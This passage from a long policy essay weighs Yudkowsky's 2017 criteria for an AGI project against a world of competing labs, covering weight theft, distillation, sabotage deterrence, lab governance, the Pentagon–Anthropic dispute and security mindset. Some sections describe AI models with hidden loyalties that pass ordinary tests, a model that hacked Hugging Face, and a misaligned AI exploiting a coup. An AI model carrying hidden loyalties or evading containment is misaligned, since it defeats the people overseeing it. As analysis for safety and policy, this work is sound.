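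Theft also removes most of a model's safeguards. The filters that block questions about bioweapons run on the lab's computers, and the thief doesn't have to install them. Whoever holds the weights can also train the model to stop refusing. CBS News quotes the cybersecurity researcher Justin Cappos, who says of open-weight models that "those safeguards are gone", and the same applies to stolen ones. Anthropic recently found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported their accounts, but it could not ban or report someone running a stolen copy.

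### Why a thief still needs chips

To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, according to the standard work on protecting weights, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of using a model at less than $5 per million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, so a terrorist group looking for help with a pathogen could probably afford it.

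A state that steals a model to win the race needs far more chips than a thief who wants a few dangerous answers. If a lab runs 100,000 copies of its model as researchers, a thief with a tenth of the chips can run only 10,000, and will also need ten times as long for a training run of the same size. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Officials can count chips and inspect the buildings that house them, but copies of a file are much harder to track. Controlling chips can therefore limit how far a thief gets in the race, but it does little to stop one who needs only a few answers.

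A thief who can't match the lab's research will also start to fall behind again once the lab trains a better model, unless the stolen model can do that research itself.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These methods range from guessing passwords to bribing staff and, at the extreme, a military takeover. One of the cheaper tools is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

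| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
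| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

Yudkowsky's adequate level is closest to RAND's level 4, because he wanted to stop routine theft by major governments, but his air-gapped room belongs to level 5. On both scales, strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software won't prevent theft if a guard takes bribes or somebody has left a spare copy on an unprotected machine.

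The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND concentrated on weights because they are easier to guard than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few people need to copy them, while an engineer can leave with the design of a model in their head. A later RAND report covers protecting such ideas separately and calls them "far harder to contain".

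### Where the labs stand

The labs' own frameworks give some indication of which attackers they expect to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, in its 2025 wording, called for strong protection against thieves who don't work for a state. Google DeepMind's framework that year recommended security roughly at RAND's level 4 for AI that can automate AI research. The recommendation was addressed to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted the framework itself might depend on whether other developers did.

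Developers' practice can lag behind such documents. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail level 2. The speaker expected this to become rarer.

In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or slightly below, citing two people familiar with the matter. This means they can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, said that neither company fully met even level 3, the Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reported. The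 report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

Anthropic replied that protection against states needs more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In ProtoThema's account, neither company disputed the rating. The assessments are anonymous and second-hand, but they fit Anthropic's earlier statement that its standard was not meant to stop a determined state.

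### When AI speeds up AI research

Greenblatt, who sorted possible futures by political will, thinks level 4 won't be enough for long. He was responding to a checklist by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, which set out what the company must get right as AI approaches and passes human ability. Bowman wanted the first AI able to replace people in every job that can be done remotely to be secure against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. Greenblatt says a lab needs at least level 5 once its AI makes AI researchers more than five times as productive, and he would want still stronger protection within about a year of that.

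Stealing a lab's model weights gains a rival more as the lab's lead grows. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when a lab's new model makes the lab's own research five times as fast. Each month, the lab gains another four months of ordinary progress on its rival, so after half a year the gap is 31 months. If the rival steals the weights at that point, it gains all 31 months at once, compared with seven if it had stolen them a year earlier. If it also has enough chips, it can continue at the faster speed.

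Greenblatt concedes that level 5 would slow a lab down considerably, especially if the lab had to reach it quickly. In a related discussion, one participant defined the aim as security that a top-priority Chinese effort would probably fail to break within two years. Another doubted that anyone could protect a file in constant use for that long. If the second participant is right, a lab that builds such a model has to expect that somebody will steal it and that its lead will be short.

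This is a strong reason to protect models from theft that doesn't depend on a pivotal act, but it applies only to some models. A lab whose model is barely better than a free one has good reason to reach level 3, to keep out criminals and protect its business. The case for going further is stronger the more capable the model is than those thieves can already get, and much stronger when the model can build its own successors.

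Isolation can contain an AI as well as keep out spies. OpenAI needed to contain its models before they hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack that *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability without breaking into anything. In distillation, it sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The competitor still needs a capable model to start from, but distillation saves it some of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. Keeping the model in an air-gapped room doesn't prevent this, because the lab sells the answers.

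In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through distillation on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The accusation does not establish how much of those companies' progress came from copying. Some of it must have come from their own research and chips, since imitation works only for a developer that can already train a strong model.

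Labs can limit how many questions each account may ask and look for suspicious patterns. They can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful to an imitator than the answer alone. However, Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such reasoning between models. All these measures inconvenience honest customers too. The surest protection is to keep the best model off the market, but a lab that depends on sales can't do that for long without losing money to a competitor that sells its best model.

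The adequate project in the memo didn't have this problem, because its plan didn't require it to sell access to its AGI. A commercial lab can at most seal off its unreleased models, and even then its research staff need access to them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a lab's rivals are superpowers, more security is not always better, even if the lab can afford it. They argue that states will sabotage a rival state's AI project before it reaches superintelligence. If the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and keeping control might let it dominate everyone else.

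Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that rivals could take against an AGI project. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Defence is difficult because, although a state could bury its data centres, construction might take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished.

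If every state understands this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claims that the AI superpowers are already in it. Barnett and Scher, who rated the risk of war in such a world as high, note that it could work through threats alone, with countries holding back to avoid provoking each other, or through attacks.

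The theory's best weapon is covert sabotage, which is easy to hide because training runs often go wrong by themselves. But a state that doesn't know it has been attacked won't be deterred, and one that mistakes a software bug for an attack may retaliate. It is also unclear when a rival should strike if several labs improve their models a little every month and sell them to the public, since no single release looks like a bid for world domination.

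### Would perfect security alarm rivals?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defence, since a country that could block a nuclear strike might feel free to launch one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that heavily fortified data centres would cause similar alarm, and that even rumours of them might. They recommend security against terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not against superpowers.

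A small calculation shows when a rival would attack. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project ends in disaster or domination, L the loss it would then suffer, C the cost of an attack (retaliation, for instance), and s the chance that an attack succeeds and removes the danger. If the rival waits, it expects to lose qL. If it attacks, it expects to lose C + (1 − s)qL. It therefore does better by attacking when

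s × q × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 20 and s is 90%. If the rival can see what the project is doing and puts q at 10%, the left side is 9 and the rival waits. If the project hides its work and the rival, fearing the worst, raises q to 30%, the left side is 27 and the rival attacks. Perfect security would reduce s to zero and make an attack pointless, but it takes time to install. Until it is complete, the rival knows it will soon lose the chance to attack, and may attack early. Although these numbers are invented, the most dangerous time seems to be while a project is becoming secure.

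Security against theft also differs from security against sabotage. A lab can make its weights impossible to copy and still depend on a power station that a missile could destroy. Stealing weights and covertly spoiling a training run are similarly escalatory, and many of the same measures prevent both. A lab that reaches level 5 may therefore leave foreign states with only violent options. It also removes a reason for restraint, since a state that expects to be able to steal the result has less need to stop the project.

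Greenblatt would accept that danger because he is more worried about a stolen model that can accelerate research. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent or delay such a model, leaving less to steal. If a lab builds one anyway, the security they recommend would leave it vulnerable to theft by the states most able to use it. Their argument is better as advice to governments on avoiding a crisis than as a reason for a lab to guard such a model poorly. It doesn't apply to theft by criminals, or to competition between labs in the same country, which can't threaten each other with military strikes.

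### The price of security

RAND acknowledges that reaching level 4 involves much larger sacrifices of convenience and speed than the levels below it. Some of the work for level 5 could take years. According to Ynet, Anthropic said in December that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security and restricted the use of its development computers. A delay like that could use up nearly all of the seven-week median lead on the Epoch index.

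Screening staff would also shrink a lab's pool of researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that at most American AI companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a clearance. If the companies dismissed them, other countries would gain their skills. Yudkowsky's demand for clearance-style screening would therefore weaken a lab in the trait he called resources.

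Better design could make security less of a burden. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first draft of requirements for level 5 data centres, aims to protect weights while keeping researchers as productive as possible. The burden would also hurt a lab less if every leading lab had to bear it. Each lab's security benefits its competitors too, so a common legal requirement makes more sense here than for a precaution that protects only the company taking it.

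### Sealed buildings and outside inspectors

Strict security can conflict with inspection. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, but each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or threaten. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab limits authorised access to a few dozen people. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

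Evaluators don't usually need the weights, though. They can question the model through software that returns only text, and a lab can limit how much data leaves the building. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for text, a one-terabyte file would take almost four months to copy. Some of the experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A limit this low would make a service with millions of customers unusable, but it could suit an unreleased model that a small team is examining.

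Inspection by a rival state is harder, because the inspectors may be spies. They would need to see what the data centre is training, and could learn valuable methods from it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. The host government would have to trust the AI to keep its secrets, the rival would have to trust it to report accurately, and each would suspect the other of having tampered with it.

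## Trustworthy command and commitment to the common good

Someone at a lab has to decide when to train the next model, whether to release it, and whether to let inspectors in. Yudkowsky's trait of trustworthy command concerns who makes these decisions, and common good commitment concerns what those people want. Under the pivotal-act plan, the two traits were hard to separate because whoever commanded the first AGI would have controlled much more than a company.

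### Legal and practical control

Yudkowsky distinguishes legal control of a project's intellectual property, in which he includes a running AGI, from practical control of it. A board may have the legal right to publish the code while the engineers hold the passwords. Practical control can also come from influence. In December 2015, he writes, Elon Musk apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI. Musk was only one member of OpenAI's board, but if he could sway a majority of it, OpenAI failed to reach even the "token" level of command. (Musk left that board in February 2018.)

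The "token" level only keeps power away from people who reject the idea of aligning AGI or who want an AGI in every household. At the "improving" level, a contract transfers control of the intellectual property from the board to the researchers who understand alignment. The researchers then have legal control, but a board that never understood the reason for the contract may still try to evade it. At the "adequate" level, every board member understands the danger, and the board accepts the technical leaders' preparations to erase the disks.

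The board thus agrees in advance that its staff may block one of its future decisions. This makes sense during the dangerous year before the pivotal act, because the project would lose its lead if the disks were erased, whereas publishing the code would, on Yudkowsky's assumptions, kill everyone.

At the "excellent" level, which Yudkowsky doubted a project should pursue, no local authority could step in and undo the safety measures. His example is Iceland's government suddenly grasping the situation and protecting a project.

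### Why one project's values could decide the future

The token level of commitment to the common good requires that nobody in the project openly praises dictatorship provided they are the dictator. The improving level requires that the leaders have publicly supported being nice to people, and that they would release a cure for cancer if they had one and could safely do so.

At the adequate level, they are committed to something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a long-run goal. Under CEV, a very advanced AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes people turned out to share.

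MIRI didn't expect the first AGI to do this, because MIRI's plan was to end the acute risk first. In a comment on his own memo, Yudkowsky wrote that training an AI to pursue CEV would be far harder than training one to accept correction. Kosoy was less sure, and suspects that "what this agent wants" is a mathematically simpler concept than "do this small task without undesirable side effects". In the short run, an adequate project needs restraint. Its leaders don't do everything that seems to them like a good idea, and their first priority is to avoid destroying humanity or wounding its spirit themselves.

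Yudkowsky thought this trait was relatively easy to satisfy in full, but that neither a mission statement about humility nor a fragile balance between humble and less humble commanders would be enough.

He set the standard this high because he expected the makers of the first AGI to give up much of its capability in order to understand it. It wouldn't be able to defend anyone against a true superintelligence, or to monitor other AGI projects discreetly, letting them do useful work while preventing them from building something lethal. Its own operators would barely be able to run it safely. Any second AGI would need such close supervision that it would be simpler and safer to have the first AGI do any further task the operators approved.

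All superhuman science and engineering would therefore go through one group of people, who could say no. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true in a milder scenario where other projects have AGI under tight monitoring, because the monitors can still refuse.

Some refusals could deprive humanity of most of what the future might have held. The group could forbid research on enhancing human intelligence, or on uploading, which means running a human mind as software. It could also block an AI built to carry out CEV, or overrule that AI when the group disliked the results. Yudkowsky imagines a universe where 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because somebody on Earth once decided, or voted, that uploaded minds weren't real people. He considers this plausibly much worse than extinction. He also rejects the defence that the decision was democratic, since almost none of the beings it affected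 would have had a vote.

### What remains without a single veto

If five labs reach AGI at about the same time and leave each other running, none of them has this veto. If one lab refuses to work on intelligence enhancement, the customer goes to another. The long-run future then depends on what many companies, governments and voters do, and much less on whether one chief executive believes in CEV.

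The argument still partly applies, because a lab might gain such a position without planning to. If its AI makes the lab's research several times faster and its rivals can't steal or copy the model, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up. The people in command would then face the same temptations as the operators of the first AGI in Yudkowsky's plan, and it would be too late to select them for humility. But a lab can prepare for this without agreeing on the ideal future. It mainly needs leaders who would refuse to take charge of everyone else, and rules that would stop them if they tried.

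More of the demand for trustworthy command still applies, because every lab's leaders still choose what to train, what to release and when to pause. They also decide whether to honor a promise once it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is still the hardest mistake to correct, because nobody can recall the copies.

Erasing the disks does less good than it would under the pivotal-act plan, where it might destroy the only AGI in the world. In the milder example with five careless labs, taking one lab out of the race lowers the total risk from 41% to 34%. Erasing the disks is also harder, because a commercial lab may run its model in many data centres, some owned by other companies, and the technical leaders may not be able to reach every copy.

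Yudkowsky's requirement that every board member understand the danger also matters somewhat less. Boards usually decide by majority, so having every member understand is a margin of safety. That margin makes sense when one bad vote could end the world, but a lab whose rivals have similar systems can manage with a reliable majority and a few people who can explain the danger to the rest.

### Shielded from outsiders or answerable to them

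Yudkowsky wanted to protect the technical leaders from their board, and the project from governments. Most plans for a world of several labs instead call for more outside scrutiny. Kokotajlo wants thousands of outside researchers to examine a lab's internal models, an agency oversees Karnofsky's imaginary company, and MIRI's draft treaty would put every large cluster of chips under international monitoring. All of these require leaders whom others can question and, if necessary, overrule.

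The case for shielding a project from outside control is that outsiders may understand less than the people they overrule. Yudkowsky says Google co-founder Larry Page expects AGI to be friendly automatically, and is therefore liable to see alignment as an attempt to keep AI "chained up". A board that shared this belief could conscientiously order staff to remove precautions. Governments also fear each other, so an official who accepts that a system is dangerous may still want it before a foreign rival has it. Each additional body that can give orders is also another that an investor or a foreign state could influence.

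The case for making a commander answerable to others is that nobody can check the commander's values from outside. Yudkowsky argued that people without a deep understanding of alignment can't distinguish useful paranoia from empty statements about safety. He concluded in 2017 that a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares. Competing labs can't all rely on this kind of trust, since the leaders of each can claim to be the trustworthy ones. Rivals also need some assurance before they agree to slow down together, and a chief executive's promise gives them little if nobody could stop the executive from breaking it.

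The two demands conflict less if a lab separates the power to stop work, for example by erasing disks, from the power to order it. The lab could let several bodies, inside and outside the company, block a release or a training run, but allow none of them to order one alone. Suppose three bodies each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release, and their mistakes are independent. The chance of a bad release is 49% if any one of them can approve it, but under 1% if all three must agree.

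Vetoes can also delay safe releases. If each body also has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe release, three vetoes would block about half of all safe releases, which is more delay than a lab in a close race can accept. The arrangement also doesn't fully address Yudkowsky's worry about governments, because an official who can only block releases can still threaten to do so unless the lab concedes something else.

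### How a small group could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives a more concrete account of the danger of unaccountable command. Anyone who seizes a country today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running, and coups can fail when enough of them refuse. AI that can do their work could remove this protection. The report considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officers as possible plotters.

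It describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. One is to replace people with AI systems openly loyal to a single leader. A president who controls an army of autonomous weapons doesn't need to worry that the troops will side with the crowd. The same could happen more gradually in a police force or a civil service, as software replaces officials who might have resigned or talked to a journalist.

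Another way is to build secret loyalties into AI. A system might appear to obey the law and its users, and pass ordinary tests, while working for the person who had it trained. A lab's chief executive could order this, or a few engineers with the right access could do it without telling anyone. If AI systems build the next generation of AI, a system with a secret loyalty might pass it on. An army that adopted such systems would unknowingly give someone else control of its weapons.

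The last is exclusive access. A few people at the leading project could have access to abilities in strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking that nobody else can match. Once AI can do research, they could set millions of copies of it to work on a plan, with few human colleagues who could notice.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone with a coup, including people inside the company. Developers should test models for hidden loyalties and protect them against tampering by their own staff. They should publish the rules their models follow, tell outsiders what the models can do, and give several independent groups access to powerful capabilities. Governments should write rules for the legitimate use of AI in the armed forces, and buy from more than one developer so that a single hidden loyalty can't spread through the state.

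The last recommendation depends on there being several labs. Competition helps protect against exclusive access. As long as the median lead on the Epoch index is about seven weeks, a plotter at one company has to expect that others will soon have similar abilities and could use them in defence. This protection would weaken if automated research made the lead much longer.

Having more labs has a mixed effect on the risk from secret loyalties. As an invented example, suppose each lab independently has a 2% chance of producing a secretly loyal model. The chance that at least one such model exists is 2% with one lab and almost 10% with five. But if a government divides its critical work among the five, and a coup can succeed only when at least three of the models are disloyal, the chance that enough are disloyal is about one in 13,000. Coups differ from catastrophic accidents in the earlier formula,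 where one failure anywhere is enough, because other people and AI systems can resist a coup.

Having several labs offers much less protection against a head of state who wants obedient machines. If one company refuses to supply them, the government only needs to find one competitor that will.

A failed or half-successful coup could also be dangerous because it might give a misaligned AI an opportunity to act for itself. Plotters who can't rely on people have to trust their AI systems with weapons and networks, and they have few humans to spare to monitor those systems. So the old demand that commanders be good people has a new, more modest purpose, which is to keep out anyone likely to attempt a coup.

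### Who controls the main labs

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Unusually, it also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose and remove some of the directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the number of directors they choose would grow to a majority of the board.

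The trust can replace the people who supervise the chief executive, but it doesn't run the company. Trustees who want to stop a particular training run would first have to hear about it, then persuade the board or change its membership, and by then the run might be over. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this provision as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also limits the trust's independence.

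OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under it. In October 2025 it reorganised that business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, less than Microsoft's 27%, but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions for allowing the change. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but may not sit on it. The company must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

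On paper, this comes close to what a multipolar world needs, because it includes a power to stop releases and outsiders can enforce that power. Its weakness is that the two boards started with almost the same members. The safety committee's chair was the only nonprofit director who wasn't also a company director, and it is hard for people to check decisions they have just made. OpenAI agreed to separate the boards a little more within a year. Legal authority may also fail in a crisis. In 2023, OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

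Elsewhere, founders or parent companies have final control. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which acquired it in 2026.

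By Yudkowsky's standard this is a poor result. He used Page and Musk to illustrate how a project could fail even the token level of command, and both now have great power over a leading lab. Their views may have changed since 2017, but if they haven't, no outside body could do much about it. Founder control protects a company against impatient shareholders, so a founder who took the danger seriously could pay for a long pause that an ordinary board would reject. But the company's conduct then depends on the founder and on whoever inherits or buys those shares.

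None of these structures says much about what happens when a government wants a lab to do something its leaders consider wrong.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. One version, Claude Gov, permits some work that the commercial version doesn't, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's contract terms still prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) show that the Pentagon at first saw no security risk in these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

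That autumn, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

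On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or possibly use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

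Governments normally reserve the supply chain label for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) that using it against a domestic company in this way was "quite escalatory and unprecedented". Amodei refused anyway. DW reported that he called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security.

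More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defence contractors could not do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers, but saw no evidence that officials really feared sabotage. They had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and were still discussing work with the company on its newer model, Mythos.

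In September, two of the three appeal judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. They relied on the fact that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that this didn't violate the company's freedom of speech.

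The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. What mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The same article reports that the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, didn't think the law covers "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

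In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

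### What the dispute means for command

Anthropic's leaders kept control of their decision, since the government excluded the company instead of forcing it to hand over an unrestricted Claude. This is some evidence that a lab can refuse a powerful government, at least when the country has independent courts and the lab has plenty of other customers. It is weaker evidence about a lab with a real AGI. The government had other suppliers, and it never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. If only one lab had a system that officials considered decisive, they would have far more reason to compel that lab to cooperate.

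The case also shows how Yudkowsky's distinction between legal and practical control applies to a company that sells its AI. According to the Northern District of California, the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude. The company has practical control while it trains a model, but very little once the model runs on someone else's classified network. A lab that wants a limit to hold there has to train it into the model, but the D.C. Circuit counted trained-in restrictions against Anthropic.

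This complicates the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups*, where Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup even when the order comes from the top of a government. A contract for "all lawful uses" wouldn't cover a coup, so in principle a developer could sign such a contract and still supply a model that refuses to help with coups. But somebody has to judge whether an order is lawful when it arrives, and a government that distrusts the model's judgement could call the refusal a risk.

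Someone who favours shielding a lab from governments can point out that officials threatened a company with ruin for keeping two restrictions they had previously accepted. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are also the areas where AI could most easily replace people who might refuse an improper order. But Hegseth's remark about a veto has some force. Voters didn't choose Anthropic's directors, and few people would want a company with worse values to decide which operations an elected government may carry out. Amodei partly conceded this when he wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

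Such limits would be better in a law passed by Congress than in a contract. A law would bind every supplier, so the government couldn't avoid the limits by changing vendors, and elected representatives would have chosen them. It would also give a lab's commanders something firmer than their own conscience to appeal to when an official asks them to exceed the limits. Until such a law exists, the limits on military AI depend on what each company is willing to refuse, and competitors can profit by refusing less.

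## A pessimistic safety culture when systems are deployed step by step

Leaders with good intentions and full control of their lab can still build a lethal system if they wrongly believe it is safe. The remaining trait, alignment mindset, amounts to a pessimistic safety culture, in which the people at a project expect alignment to be hard and dangerous. Yudkowsky thought it the hardest of the six traits to acquire, because nobody could give a project clear instructions for improving at it.

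### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

The idea comes from computer security. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, divides how good security experts think into two parts. The easier part is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is asking which of your own assumptions might be wrong and designing the system so that it doesn't depend on them.

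Suppose a website has to check its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid realises that an attacker might read the password file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk. They might also encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer still has to recover the passwords to check them, so an attacker may be able to make it recover them too. Using seven keys hidden in seven places wouldn't help much, because an attacker who can read two hidden places can probably read the others.

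Someone with a security mindset asks whether the computer needs to store the passwords. It can instead store a one-way hash of each password, a string of characters that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file still has nothing the computer will accept as a password. A good designer would hide the file anyway, in case the hash has an undiscovered flaw, but only as a second line of defence.

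Random testing is a poor way to find the flaws that matter. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them cause a fault, a tester who tries a billion random inputs a second will almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from any process that selects for unusual results, not only from an enemy. AI training is one such process, since it selects whatever behaviour earns a high score.

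Yudkowsky once discussed an AI that might suddenly improve itself overnight, with nobody watching. The other person thought such fast progress unlikely, but Yudkowsky replied that the designers shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a person approves, so that it is safe at any speed. It should also wait for permission before using a new ability, because an operator might not be able to say no in time.

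People with this mindset also dislike faults that seem harmless. Some companies used to send email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, presumably thinking that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

### What the memo demands

At the "token" level of alignment mindset, some leaders vaguely understand that an AI doesn't automatically do what the boss wants, and they have hired people who at least pretend to do technical work on the problem. At the "improving" level, the safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and the leaders have ordinary paranoia and expect alignment to take some extra effort.

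At the "adequate" level, everyone expects alignment to be terribly hard and understands that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Staff have written down the assumptions the project's safety depends on, and they monitor whether these are true. Yudkowsky wants the assumptions stated without reference to goals, so presumably "this computer has no outside connection" would qualify but "this system is safe" would not. The technical lead, whom nobody can overrule, must already have invented deep new safety measures. In 2017 Yudkowsky credited only himself and Paul Christiano with attempting such work. Christiano later became a prominent critic of Yudkowsky's pessimism.

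Without the pivotal act, the demand to aim for a minimal AGI that can stop the next project no longer applies, and a lab's customers reward it for making its systems more capable. The main reason for the rest of the standard is that nobody can correct a mistake that kills everyone. That reason applies to any lab with a powerful enough system, whatever it plans to do about its rivals.

Competition is another reason for pessimism. A lab in a continuing race has to be right about every new model, whereas a project that carried out a successful pivotal act could take its time afterwards. If each model carries an independent 2% risk of an irreversible catastrophe, ten successive models carry a risk of about 18%. This figure holds only if the lab learns nothing along the way, and Yudkowsky's critics think it can learn a great deal.

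### The case for learning from experience

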